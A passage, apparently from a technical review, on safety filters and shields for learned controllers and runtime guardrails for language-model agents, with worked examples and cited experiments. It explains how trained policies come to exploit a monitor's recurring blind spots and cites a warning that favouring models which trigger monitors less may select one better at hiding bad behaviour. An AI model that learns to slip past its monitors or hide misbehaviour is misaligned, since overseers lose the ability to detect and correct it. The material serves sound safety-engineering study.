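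For example, suppose the cart's filter allows for disturbances of up to 1 m/s² and so keeps the margin d − v²/8 above zero, but on a calm day the brakes deliver the full 5 m/s². At 10 m/s, each tenth of a second of braking then adds about 25 centimetres to the margin, and each tenth of a second of coasting uses up about a metre. If the policy always proposes coasting, the filter allows it for about one step in five, and the cart jerks between braking and coasting all the way to the wall.

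Another cause is that the filter acts in steps, and the machine holds each command until the next check. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) points out that the worst states are those in which the command has no immediate effect on the barrier function h. The filter is inactive in these states and lets any command through for at least one step. A cart standing still 1 centimetre from a wall is in such a state, because at zero speed no acceleration changes h at that instant. If the policy proposes full acceleration towards the wall, a filter that acts ten times a second lets it through, and the cart hits the wall at about 0.3 m/s before the next check.

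Chattering can also undermine the model that the filter's guarantee depends on. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, note that the tests used to derive the model and its error bounds may not have included such rapid changes of command. The real errors may then exceed those bounds.

They traced the chattering of predictive filters to the objective, which counts only the correction at the next step. Such a filter can wait until the system is very close to the boundary and then correct it hard. Their version instead minimizes the sum of the corrections over M steps,

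Σⱼ w(j) ‖π(xⱼ) − uⱼ‖², for j = 0, …, M − 1,

where w(j) is the weight of each step. It therefore intervenes earlier and more gently, and it keeps the original guarantee because the safety constraints are the same. With M = 10, the average swing of a real drone near the boundary fell from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres. The price is that the filter has to simulate what the policy would propose next, so a single proposed action is no longer enough.

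Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, note that a shield that intervenes only at the last moment can similarly make a robot oscillate at the edge of the safe region or get stuck. Their shield checks whether the policy would remain safe for N steps. If not, it simulates the shielded robot, updates a temporary copy of the learner's value estimates and uses that copy to choose an action. They prove that the robot never breaks the safety rule, but they expect it to find the best shielded route only under further conditions, including a complete model, a long enough horizon and an environment that does not change.

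### Stability of the training process

A sound wrapper prevents crashes, which usually end a training run, so it can make runs longer and let the learner practise the later parts of its task. Longer runs do not ensure that the learner's updates converge. An algorithm that already converges will still do so under a fixed shield, but the shield cannot make a non-convergent algorithm converge.

A shield that changes during training also changes the learner's environment. In the tests by Brorholt and colleagues, the temporary drops in reward began with the adaptive shield's first update, after 1,000 runs. Until then, the shield had almost no data, so it classified nearly every action as too risky and mostly permitted only the least risky ones. The updated shield was very different, so the learner in effect faced a new environment.

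The drop may occur partly because the learner has never tested its estimates for blocked actions. In the earlier grid example, the estimate for the blocked action "accelerate" stayed at zero while the estimates for the permitted actions became negative. If a new shield permits accelerating at that point, the learner will choose it at once because it has the highest estimate.

Updating more often did not consistently help or harm. The table gives the average reward of the final policies in three environments. In "antlion", an ant has to get around a predator. In "sinkholes", the learner has to avoid holes on its way to several goals. "Gravity" is the task with checkpoints near a gravity well.

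| Training runs between updates | Antlion | Sinkholes | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −10.7 | 78.7 | −2.3 |
| 500 | −10.5 | 84.8 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.3 | 57.1 | 8.3 |
| 2,000 | 6.1 | 57.9 | 12.9 |

Rewards were much lower with frequent updates in two environments and higher in the third. All three were small simulations in which the learner kept a table of values. A neural network shares parameters between states, so a new shield could also disturb what the network had learned about states where the permitted actions stayed the same.

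### Building stability into the learner

Engineers can also place stability in the policy itself. One way is to restrict training to policies that satisfy a Lyapunov condition, as Chen and colleagues do for linear controllers. Another is to choose a structure that is stable for every setting of its parameters. For the robot on the floor, a network could represent a bowl-shaped function E(x, y) whose lowest point is the target, and the policy could always command motion straight downhill:

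command = −∇E, so that dE/dt = −‖∇E‖².

Then E is itself a Lyapunov function. Training can change the shape of the bowl, but the robot will still reach the bottom. This simple construction works because the robot moves exactly as commanded, but a machine with momentum needs a more elaborate one.

A limit L on the network's sensitivity can also help to prove stability, but only when combined with facts about the system it controls. Suppose the system's state follows xₖ₊₁ = 0.5xₖ + uₖ, the policy outputs zero at x = 0, and L = 0.4. The state then shrinks by at least 10 per cent at every step, whatever else the network does. If the state follows xₖ₊₁ = 1.2xₖ + uₖ, the same limit no longer proves stability. Lowering it to L = 0.1 guarantees instability, because the policy is then too weak to stop the state from growing by at least 10 per cent per step.

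In their overview of methods, Schoellig and colleagues list guarantees based on Lipschitz bounds for neural networks that model a machine's dynamics, and input-to-state stability for recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. Both results are about the learned model, so engineers still need a controller design that turns them into a guarantee for the whole system.

A third option is to train the policy freely and look for a certificate afterwards. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, did this for networks that steered a simulated car along a straight path. Their method has four steps:

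1. A program simulates the car from random starting states.
2. It fits a quadratic function W that falls along the recorded paths.
3. A solver searches the region between the permitted starting states and the unsafe states for any point where W fails to fall. If it finds one, the program simulates the car from there and fits W again.
4. Once the solver proves that no such point exists, the program looks for a value of W whose contour encloses all the starting states and none of the unsafe ones.

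The car cannot cross this contour, so a car that starts within 1 unit of the path, pointing nearly along it, never gets more than 5 units away. The proof does not show that the car settles on the path, because step 3 leaves out the starting region, where the car could weave from side to side forever. The method handled networks with up to 1,000 neurons, and its average running time ranged from half a minute to about 12 minutes, depending on the network.

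A proof of asymptotic stability would require W to decrease everywhere except at the target. Chen and colleagues cite 2025 work by Long, Cortés and Atanasov that certifies the stability of reinforcement-learning policies with a generalized Lyapunov function. They add that this and similar work on stabilizing learned controllers does not address the effect of adding a safety filter.

The robot shows why that omission matters. Both of its policies have a valid Lyapunov function of the downhill kind, E = x²/2 + y²/2 for the first and E = x²/2 + 3y² for the second. With the filter on, the robot can stop at (4, 0) under either policy, and E no longer falls there. Input-to-state stability still applies if engineers treat the filter's corrections as a disturbance, but it only limits how far from the target the robot can end up. At (4, 0) the correction is a constant 4 m/s, and the robot stays 4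 metres from the target.

Adding a Lyapunov condition to the filter does not reliably solve the problem either. Mestres and colleagues note that two earlier designs of this kind can create unwanted equilibria in the interior of the safe set, where a plain barrier filter creates none.

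## Whether the learner's own safety matters if the filter holds

A sound safety filter keeps a robot from hitting an obstacle under any policy, even one that leaves the robot stuck in front of it. If the filter always holds, an engineer might reasonably ignore what the policy proposes and judge only what the robot does.

### A proof that safety and performance separate

The best argument for this view is a theorem in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues consider tasks in which the probability of failure must be exactly zero. No practical algorithm can directly find the best policy among those that never fail, so the paper proposes putting a filter in the training environment, letting an ordinary algorithm maximize the task reward there, and then running the finished policy with the same filter.

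As with shields, there is a proof that training with the filter is safe from the first step and that convergent algorithms still converge. The main result is that filtering does not reduce performance in the long run. If training comes within ε of the best total reward in the filtered environment, the filtered policy's total reward is also within ε of that of the best policy that never fails.

The proof compares two equations for the highest achievable total, V. With φ(s, a) as the action the filter executes when the policy proposes a, they are

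filtered environment: V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE[V(s′)] }

safe policies only: V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] }.

As a runs through all possible proposals, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe actions. The two maxima therefore cover the same choices, so the equations have the same solution.

This argument holds even if the policy proposes unsafe actions. Action aliasing can slow training, but it does not lower the best achievable reward. The designer also does not need a safety term in the reward, and can reuse one filter for many tasks as long as the machine's physics and the definition of failure stay the same.

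### What "sufficiently permissive" demands

The theorem assumes that every training run starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the physics, the reward rule and the filter do not change over time. Its most demanding assumption is a perfect filter, which executes only actions after which every possible next state lies in the largest safe set, and leaves all such actions unchanged.

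The cart's barrier filter with α = 1 is not perfect, because at 15 metres and 10 m/s it brakes when the learner proposes to accelerate, even though accelerating would be safe. The filter prevents crashes, but the theorem does not guarantee that the cart can reach the best safe performance, because the fastest safe delivery may need an action that the filter blocks.

For most machines, nobody can compute a perfect filter. Oh and colleagues put the limit for grid methods at about six continuous state variables, while the simulated car in their experiments had 40 or 72 sensor readings, depending on the task. They therefore trained a fallback policy and a safety critic, and used them to build two filters. One relied on the critic's estimate, and the other worked like an implicit monitor, simulating up to 100 steps of the fallback after each proposed action.

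In one task the car had to drive past four pillars to a goal, and in the other it had to circle quickly inside a square of walls. With the simulating filter, the car never broke a safety rule in any of the five runs of each task while the task policy was training. The critic-based filter allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two methods without a filter.

These results support the claim about safe training well, but the violation counts leave out the fallback policy's earlier training, which took 2 million steps, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 in the main comparison. The filtered policies also earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones, but this is less direct evidence for the theorem, because nobody knows the best safe reward for these tasks.

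*FAITH* includes a task for which the best safe reward is known. A vehicle must stay between −1 and 1 on a line, with its acceleration limited to 1, although its reward is highest at −2 and 2. The best safe controller scores −219.37. A policy trained through an exact barrier filter scored −219.40, and one trained through FAITH's learned filter scored −220.64. Neither committed a violation from starting states where safety was possible. A cautious barrier filter based on a simplified model reduced the score to −241.39. The lost reward in this task therefore came from the filter's strictness, as the theorem would suggest. On a simulated humanoid robot, FAITH raised the share of safe runs from 80.37 to 99.95 per cent and kept 97 per cent of the unfiltered reward.

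### Policies that cooperate with their filter

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues extend the theorem to competitive games. In their main example, two four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a small field, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. A perfect filter in this game must keep its robot safe whatever the opponent does.

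A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player can do better by changing policy alone. Wu and colleagues prove that an equilibrium reached with perfect filters is also an equilibrium of the original game, provided that both players use only safe policies. If a player could gain in the original game by switching to another safe policy, the filter would let that policy's actions through unchanged. The player could then make the same gain in the filtered game, so the filtered game would not have been in equilibrium.

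In simulation, policies trained with the filter won 76.5 per cent of their games, and the best policies trained without a filter won 56 per cent. Adding the same filter after training to policies that had trained without it raised their share of games without a violation by up to 22 percentage points, but none then won more than 54 per cent. In a version with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter after training cut one method's win rate from 68.1 to 46 per cent. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies, unlike the filter-trained ones, had not learned to work with the filter.

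This supports judging the policy and filter as one system, since a policy's performance on its own did not reliably predict its performance with a filter. The learned filter was also imperfect. Robots trained with the filter still broke a safety rule in 10 per cent of the simulated games. Against a human opponent, a real robot did so in two of ten trials as attacker and one of ten as defender. Wu and colleagues leave guarantees for imperfect filters as an open question.

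### When an assumption fails

Suppose two policies each drive the cart towards the wall at 10 m/s, with a filter that brakes fully at 10 metres. The late policy always proposes to coast. The early policy brakes at 2.5 m/s² from 25 metres and stops 5 metres short of the wall. Both are safe while the filter's assumptions hold. The table shows what happens when one of those assumptions fails.

| Failure | Late policy | Early policy |
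|---|---|---|
| Wrong model: a wet track limits braking to 2.5 m/s² | hits the wall at 7.1 m/s | stops 5 m short |
| Missing state: the filter ignores brake temperature, and hot brakes manage only 3 m/s² | hits the wall at 6.3 m/s | stops 5 m short |
| Late sensing: readings arrive 0.3 seconds late | hits the wall at 5.5 m/s | stops 2 m short |
| Faulty sensing: the measured distance is 4 m too long | hits the wall at 6.3 m/s | stops 1 m short |
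| Unlisted hazard: a person stands 3 m in front of the wall | hits the person at 5.5 m/s | stops 2 m short |
| Someone removes the filter | hits the wall at 10 m/s | stops 5 m short |

With the late policy, the filter is the cart's only protection. The early policy adds a second layer, but not an independent one, because it uses the same distance sensor as the filter. If the measured distance is 6 metres too long, the cart crashes under both policies, at 7.7 m/s with the late policy and 2.2 m/s with the early one.

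A defender of separation can reply that engineers should put the extra margin in the filter, where they can verify it. A filter that started braking earlier would prevent every crash in the table except the last. But each margin makes the filter stricter than a perfect one, so engineers lose some of the performance the theorem guarantees.

A margin also helps only with hazards that resemble the ones the engineers considered. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) gives a rough measure of this problem for monitors written by AI coding agents. The agents wrote programs to play the video game Seaquest, then wrote monitors to detect when those programs were failing. Each agent saw up to three examples of its program failing after a change to the game. The monitors missed 4 per cent of failures caused by changes the agent had seen, and 19 per cent of those caused by a separate set of unseen changes.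 The second figure rises to 24 per cent if three sessions that produced no monitor count as never raising an alarm.

### Multiplying two failure rates

If a filter sometimes fails, the probability of harm at each step is

P(harm) = P(unsafe proposal) × P(filter misses it, given an unsafe proposal).

Suppose the filter misses 1 unsafe proposal in 10,000. A policy that proposes unsafe actions half the time then causes harm once in 20,000 steps on average. A policy that proposes them once in 1,000 steps causes harm once in 10 million steps, or 500 times less often. At ten steps a second, the first policy causes harm about every 33 minutes and the second about every 12 days. To make the first policy as safe as the second, engineers would need a filter that misses only 1 unsafe proposal in 5 million.

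This calculation is only an illustration. It treats every miss as harmful, although a filter can often correct a miss at the next step. But it shows that the learner's own safety matters whenever the miss rate is above zero.

Engineers who need to demonstrate a very low accident rate would need much less testing if they could measure the formula's two factors separately, rather than their product, and reuse the filter's miss rate after retraining the policy. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) calls this solution illusory because the miss rate depends on the policy.

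### Why the miss rate depends on the learner

A filter usually handles some kinds of unsafe proposal better than others. Its overall miss rate is therefore an average,

miss rate = Σᵢ (share of unsafe proposals that are of kind i) × (miss rate for kind i),

and training can change the shares. Suppose that 99 per cent of a policy's unsafe proposals are ordinary, and the filter catches all of them. The other 1 per cent are unusual, and the filter misses 1 in 100 of these, so its overall miss rate is 1 in 10,000. If the policy proposes unsafe actions half the time and training then removes nine tenths of the ordinary ones, unsafe proposals fall from 50 to about 5.5 per cent of steps. But the miss rate rises to about 9 in 10,000, and the harm stays exactly the same.

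Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in a driving simulator. They saved a neural-network controller at five points during training and tested each version on the same 2,400 scenarios, with varying routes and traffic levels. A separate monitor used a laser scanner and conventional software to detect obstacles and apply the brakes. For each crash, they replayed the run with the monitor able to brake in the last two seconds. The monitor's coverage is the share of these crashes that it prevented, or 1 minus its miss rate.

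The table compares the second and fifth versions of the controller. Crashes are per kilometre.

| Traffic | Crashes without monitor, 2nd / 5th | Coverage, 2nd / 5th | Crashes with monitor, 2nd / 5th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 / 0.29 | 76% / 57% | 0.120 / 0.125 |
| More pedestrians | 0.48 / 0.32 | 73% / 54% | 0.130 / 0.147 |
| More vehicles | 0.69 / 0.51 | 75% / 60% | 0.173 / 0.204 |
| More of both | 0.74 / 0.55 | 74% / 60% | 0.192 / 0.220 |

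The fifth version was much safer than the second on its own, but with the monitor it crashed more often at every level of traffic. The difference was tiny in normal traffic. With more vehicles, the fifth version crashed 26 per cent less often than the second without the monitor and 18 per cent more often with it. If engineers had estimated the monitored accident rate from the fifth version's unmonitored crash rate and the coverage measured for the second, their estimate would have been 39 per cent too low.

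The monitor took no part in training, so the controller was never rewarded for getting around it. Training removed many of the crashes the monitor could have prevented. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists, not as a claim about how common it is. The simulated car was far more dangerous than any real product, and the design left out accidents caused by unnecessary braking. Even the fifth version was safer with the monitor than without it, and safer than the first version with the monitor.

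Engineers should also consider the controller when they rate a monitor. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) separates safety gain, the improvement over the unmonitored system, from residual hazard, the danger that remains. In normal traffic, the monitor prevented 0.38 crashes per kilometre with the second controller and 0.165 with the fifth, but the remaining crash rates were almost equal. A large safety gain may therefore only show that the controller was bad.

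A later experiment found the same shift, but with a better outcome. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, trained a simulated robot arm to place a cube in a tray, while an AI model judged from a camera image whether each attempt had succeeded. The simulator's own record determined which attempts the policy learned from. Training raised the success rate from 66.8 to 97 per cent. In some failures, the robot kept holding the cube above the tray floor. The judge wrongly accepted 31.1 per cent of these failures from the untrained policy and 50 per cent from the trained one.

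In a larger share of the remaining failures, the cube hung below the tray's rim, which hid the gap beneath the cube. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 such cases and none of 160 with the cube above the rim. But failures had become so rare that undetected ones fell from 5 to 0.9 per cent of attempts. The way the program fitted the policy to its data also caused part of the rise in the miss rate, since the rate rose to 41.4 per cent when the program refitted the policy to all attempts, successful or not.

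In both experiments, training made the remaining failures harder to detect. The whole system becomes safer only if the drop in failures outweighs the drop in the monitor's detection rate, so engineers need to test the policy and monitor together after each round of training.

### Training towards the filter's errors

A learner that trains through an imperfect filter can learn to cause more harm. It earns the reward of the safe replacement when the filter blocks a proposal, and the reward of the unsafe action when the filter misses one. If the unsafe action earns more, training makes the proposals that the filter misses more likely. In the earlier calculation, suppose that training also raises the unusual proposals from 0.5 to 5 per cent of steps. The policy then proposes unsafe actions a fifth as often as at the start, but causes ten times the harm.

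This happens only if the filter's errors recur in similar situations, because the learner can't learn a pattern from random misses. Even then, training discourages a proposal the filter misses if it leads to a crash that loses many points.

The vehicle on a line in *FAITH* meets both conditions. The reward is highest outside the permitted range, and one of the tested barrier filters was designed as if the vehicle could change its speed instantly. With a gain α of 3, this filter permits a speed of 1.5 at half a unit from the edge, but the vehicle needs 1.125 units to stop from that speed. The policy trained with this filter was unsafe in every run, yet its score of −187.46 was better than that of the best safe controller. With a gain of 0.5, the same type of filter kept 99.95 per cent of runs safe.

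An engineer who looked only at rewards would have preferred the unsafe policy. The experiment does not show how much of the danger came from training through the filter, because *FAITH* did not take a policy trained elsewhere and test it behind the same faulty filter. The task also directly rewarded leaving the safe range. When the researchers cut the maximum safety weight used in training FAITH's own filter to a quarter of its value, almost no runs of this task stayed safe, but 95 per cent of runs on a simulated driving task still did.

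In another experiment, Guan and colleagues separated the effect of consistent errors from that of random ones. The judge's verdicts decided which attempts the policy learned from. A control version kept the same number of correct and mistaken verdicts in each batch but assigned the mistakes to attempts at random. In the worst of eight settings, the final success rate was 75.8 per cent with the judge's actual verdicts and 92.8 per cent with the randomized ones. In four settings, failures of the kinds under study were clearly more common with the actual verdicts. Results in the other four were inconclusive. Learning from the judge was still usually better than not learning. In an earlier run, it reduced these failures in six of seven settings and increased them in one.

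Some designers therefore don't rely on the shield alone. *RECREG* (2026) trains a task policy and a backup policy at the same time and builds its shield from the backup. Early in training, this shield may allow unsafe actions, so the task policy's updates also account for safety.

Engineers could produce a similar effect when they choose between models, even if the filter is absent from training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that if developers favour versions of a model that trigger a monitor less often, they might pick one that is better at hiding bad behaviour. The paper says this effect is likely to be minor in practice, but recommends keeping monitors as independent as possible of the methods used in training.

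### Which facts decide

The case for ignoring the learner's safety is strongest when the filter's miss rate is practically zero. A rate that low requires a complete list of hazards, a model whose errors have known limits, and sensors that engineers can verify. Bloomfield and Rushby's drone in a fixed block of airspace comes close to meeting these conditions, but a car in city traffic does not.

Training a policy to cooperate with its filter makes sense if the policy will always run with that filter. But if someone may later remove or replace the filter, or move the policy to another machine, the policy's unfiltered proposals matter, and the removal experiments show that these proposals can be very unsafe.

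The third fact is whether the task rewards dangerous behavior. A policy rewarded for keeping a pendulum upright has little to gain from a filter's mistakes, but a delivery cart's policy gets more reward for driving fast, so it can gain when the filter fails to slow the cart. A policy that keeps training after deployment also has more chances to find where its filter fails.

If engineers decide that the learner must be safer, a correction penalty discourages only the unsafe proposals that the filter catches. A missed proposal goes through unchanged, so the distance between the proposed and executed actions is zero and the learner receives no penalty. Reducing these missed proposals requires a training signal that does not come from the filter, such as a penalty for crashes in a simulator or a check that uses a different sensor.

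## Runtime guardrails on language-model agents

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, connected to tools that let it send email, spend money, edit files or control a machine. The model writes text, and the surrounding software turns some of it into tool calls. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) describes a guardrail for such an agent as a monitor that inspects a proposed action and blocks it, rewrites it or passes it to someone else before it takes effect. The guardrail is therefore a safety wrapper, with the language model as the learner and the tool call as the proposed action.

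### What a filter needs

The cart's filter relied on a state, a model of consequences, a definition of failure and a safe fallback. An agent that shops online has most of these only in a weaker form.

| Ingredient | Cart | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | measured distance and speed | web pages as text, plus a learned internal summary of them |
| Model of consequences | an equation for braking | learned from data or a simulator |
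| Set of failures | distance below zero | easy to define for a budget, hard for "misled the customer" |
| Safe fallback | full braking | none that always works |

An agent's world includes other people's inboxes, bank accounts and intentions, which no sensor measures. A guardrail usually works from a trace, the record of the agent's messages and tool calls. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replayed recorded runs from two security benchmarks through a monitor that checks temporal rules. It concluded that the monitor's value depends as much on what the trace records as on what the rule language can express. For example, a monitor can't enforce a rule against emailing confidential text to outsiders if the trace doesn't show which file the text came from.

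A learned summary of the state can also leave out what matters for safety. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories may lead to the same reward predictions but differ in a fact that determines which action is safe. For example, an agent could get very good at finding cheap flights without keeping track of whether the user has agreed to pay.

*What Can Be Enforced?* lists four further difficulties. The guardrail may misjudge whether a condition holds, such as whether a text is confidential. Some actions are irreversible, the data in an action can be arbitrarily large, and a web page or email from a stranger can influence what the agent proposes. The paper therefore limits "certified safety" to guarantees that either take the guardrail's judgments about such conditions as given or bound a risk under stated statistical assumptions.

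Refusing to act is a good fallback for an agent about to send an email, but a poor one for an agent steering a car towards an obstacle.

### A game between a person and an AI system

In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) proposed a way to extend safety filters to AI systems that talk to people. They define safety as continuing to meet a person's critical needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin. They treat these needs as constraints and include the person's other preferences in the objective.

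In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot tells the child to get a bowl, which is harmless, but a few steps later the child puts a metal bowl in the microwave. A safe chatbot would have asked for a microwave-safe bowl at the start. Like the cart's filter, the chatbot has to act well before the harm would occur.

The formal model is a game in which the AI system and the person take actions that change the world and each other's internal states. The AI system cannot observe all of this, so the safety analysis uses its own internal state z, for instance a network's encoding of the conversation so far. This state changes according to

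z′ = f(z, a, b, o),

where a is the AI system's action, b the person's action and o what the system observes. The failure set contains every internal state in which the system assesses that a critical need may have been violated. Designers can specify these needs as general rules, or the system can draw on common sense, direct feedback from the user, or inferences from the user's behaviour.

If ℓ(z) is the margin to the failure set, the value of a starting state is

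V(z₀) = max over AI policies of ( min over allowed human behaviours of ( min over all future times t of ℓ(zₜ) ) ).

This is the reachability value from the cart example, with the person in place of the worst-case disturbance. The AI system must have a safe response to anything the person might plausibly do, but this doesn't require assuming that people are hostile. Designers choose which behaviour to include, and could, for example, exclude cases in which someone knowingly harms themselves. The more behaviour they include, the more cautious the system has to be.

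The proposed filter works like a Simplex system, with a fallback policy, a monitor and a rule for replacing rejected actions. Bajcsy and Fisac state a theorem similar to the Simplex guarantee. Whatever the task policy proposes, the internal state never enters the failure set if the monitor judges the starting state safe under the fallback, the monitor predicts accurately, and the person stays within the allowed behaviour.

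The theorem is about the system's internal state, so it protects the person only if that state reflects what is happening to them. Bajcsy and Fisac mention a chatbot that makes a racist remark and may not detect the psychological harm. Its internal state could then stay outside the failure set even though the person is hurt.

Bajcsy and Fisac argue that their proposed safety filter will improve as AI models do, because better models will understand people and hazards better. As anecdotal evidence, they gave GPT-4 a conversation about making popcorn, and its response included a warning that the bowl might not be suitable for a microwave. But in their design, the filter and the task policy use the same internal state, so if the encoder leaves a hazard out of that state, both may miss it. Wang and colleagues call this common-mode failure and associate it with models that share representations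 and data. Bloomfield and Rushby's conventional monitors avoid the problem but cannot follow a conversation. Bajcsy and Fisac also accept that learned components will probably limit such filters to statistical assurances for the foreseeable future.

### Training a guardrail on consequences

*From Refusal to Recovery* (2026), by Pandya, Bland and colleagues including Bajcsy and Fisac, presents a working filter, which the 2024 paper did not. The guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, trained further by reinforcement learning. It reads a text description of the situation and estimates how close to failure the system will come after each possible action.

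The latent filters for robot arms used the same idea with camera images. Here the latent state z is the language model's encoding of text, and the training target is

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s′) + γ min{ ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) },

where s′ is the state of the simulated world after action a, and ℓ(s′) is its actual margin to failure. Suppose an action leaves a car 6 metres from the nearest obstacle, but even the best later steering has a value of −1. With γ = 0.9, the target is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.3. The guardrail overrides actions with a value of zero or less, so it would block this one although the car has not yet hit anything.

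The margin comes from what happens in the simulator, while many other guardrails learn from text labels or from the result of a single step.

In the driving task, a simulated car moves at constant speed, and the controller can only steer left, right or straight ahead. The car must reach the far end of a road without leaving it or hitting an obstacle. The table gives results for several guardrails as percentages of runs. The first guardrail has direct access to the car's true position. Both single-step versions learned from judgements of individual actions.

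| Guardrail | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| True position, trained on consequences | 85.2 | 13.2 |
| Single-step, judged by the guardrail above | 81.9 | 16.2 |
| ReGuard | 77.3 | 18.8 |
| Single-step, judged by a language model | 44.4 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no extra training | 39.5 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 31.7 | 68.2 |

The two single-step guardrails differ only in which judge rated the actions, so comparing them shows how much the training signal matters. Single-step training worked well with a good judge, but that judge had access to the true position and had itself learned from consequences. The results for GPT-5 and GPT-4o are weak evidence about newer models or longer reasoning.

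ReGuard's monitor is far from sound. It recognized 99 per cent of the actions from which its fallback could recover, but only 56 per cent of those from which the fallback could not. It approved the other 44 per cent, which led to failure, because it overestimated what the fallback could do.

Pandya and colleagues then used the same guardrail to protect three agents of different sizes, and it produced the highest success rate with all three. They compared it with a version of Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe text, which they retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. That version had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation whenever it detected danger, and a real car cannot stop instantly. With this version, the share of cars that reached the goal was no higher than without a guardrail.

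Adding a recovery policy to the classifier hardly helped, even when the policy could steer well by itself. The classifier checked only the next step, so it often flagged the danger too late for any steering to prevent the crash. It had learned something close to the constraint set, while ReGuard had learned an approximation of the safe set.

The same problem appears in the shopping test, which involves no physics. An agent has to bring a shopping cart below $50 before checkout and can remove at most five items. In one case, the cart held seven items worth $469.89. The unguarded agent began by removing items worth $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. Success was then impossible, because removing the two most expensive items, at $209.99 and $101.99, would have left the total at $50.99. The agent's final cart came to $118.98. ReGuard removed a different set of five items and finished at $40.94.

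ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and so did GPT-4o without extra training for the task. The three unguarded Llama models each succeeded with four or five. Eight carts are too few to show that ReGuard is reliably better than the Llama models, and the tie with GPT-4o suggests that a capable general model may not need special training for a task this simple.

In the driver-assistance test, the guardrail could not steer at all. It had to persuade a driver, played by another language model, to steer safely. To choose its words, it combined two scores for each possible next piece of text:

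probability ∝ exp[ (base score + β × safety value) / T ].

The base score keeps the sentence fluent, β sets the weight given to safety, and T controls the randomness. In the main test, the guardrail gave advice only when the driver's intended action looked dangerous. Of the two simulated drivers, one had no special instructions and the other followed advice only if it seemed urgent.

| Driver | Reached the goal, alone / guarded | Failed, alone / guarded |
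|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 44.9% / 64.2% | 54.7% / 25.4% |
| Listens only to urgent advice | 26.4% / 41.6% | 67.8% / 57.1% |

The guardrail learned to adapt its wording and stressed the danger to the second driver, but more than half of the runs with that driver still failed. The guardrail's prompt already contained the correct steering direction, supplied by the guardrail that had access to the true position, so the experiment tested whether it could persuade a driver, not whether it could identify the safe direction.

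Pandya and colleagues name two main limitations of their method. It needs a simulator that can reliably determine whether an outcome was safe, and many agent tasks don't have one. Each guardrail also enforces one fixed definition of failure, so a user with different needs requires a new guardrail.

### Checking actions against written rules

When no simulator exists, a guardrail may still have a written policy to work from. Chen, Kang and Li (2025) built *ShieldAgent*, a guardrail that checks the actions of web agents against rules taken from documents such as company handbooks or the EU AI Act.

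A language model first extracts individual policies from the documents and translates them into temporal logic, the notation that shields use. It then splits vague rules into more specific ones, merges duplicates and groups the rules by type of action. Human experts can correct the result. When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the relevant rules and works out which of their conditions are true, for example whether the user has confirmed a deletion. To do this, it can search the agent's history, ask a trained model yes-or-no questions or call a content-moderation service. A program then checks each rule.

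A broken rule does not always block the action. Each rule r has a learned weight θᵣ, and the guardrail computes

P(act) = (1/Z) exp( sum of θᵣ over the rules that hold if the agent acts ),

and in the same way P(don't act), with Z chosen so that the two add up to 1. It approves the action if P(act) − P(don't act) is at least a threshold ε.

Suppose an agent wants to delete a customer's record. One rule requires the customer's confirmation and has weight 2, and another requires a logged reason and has weight 1. Not deleting breaks neither rule. If only the logged reason is missing, P(act) is about 0.27 and the difference is −0.46. If only the confirmation is missing, P(act) is about 0.12 and the difference is −0.76. With ε = −0.5, the guardrail permits the deletion that lacks a logged reason and blocks the one that lacks confirmation.

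ShieldAgent weights its rules because the automatic translation makes mistakes and strictly enforcing every rule would block many harmless actions. The weights also make it a weaker kind of shield than the one for the water tank. ShieldAgent checks the current action against the history, but it does not search a model of the environment for a safe continuation. Its formal check also relies on learned models for many of its facts.

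In a test on about 3,000 recorded runs, many of which attackers had manipulated, ShieldAgent classified 90 to 92 per cent correctly, compared with 81 to 85 per cent for the earlier GuardAgent. It wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of safe runs. Checking each run took more than 30 seconds, which is too slow for driving a car, though perhaps acceptable for online shopping.

A second test ran the guardrail alongside a live agent on six websites and measured the share of completed tasks in which the agent followed the policies. With the guardrail, this share rose from 22.8 to 50.7 per cent on a software-development site and from 67.9 to 80.5 per cent on a map site. About half of the completed tasks on the first site and a fifth on the second still involved a violation.

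### Single replies and whole runs

Many guardrails in use are simpler than ReGuard or ShieldAgent. They classify each prompt or reply into categories such as hate speech or self-harm, and block it if necessary. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) compares these classifiers with robot shields. A classifier scores an output after the model has produced it, while a shield predicts where an action would lead and intervenes before the robot carries it out.

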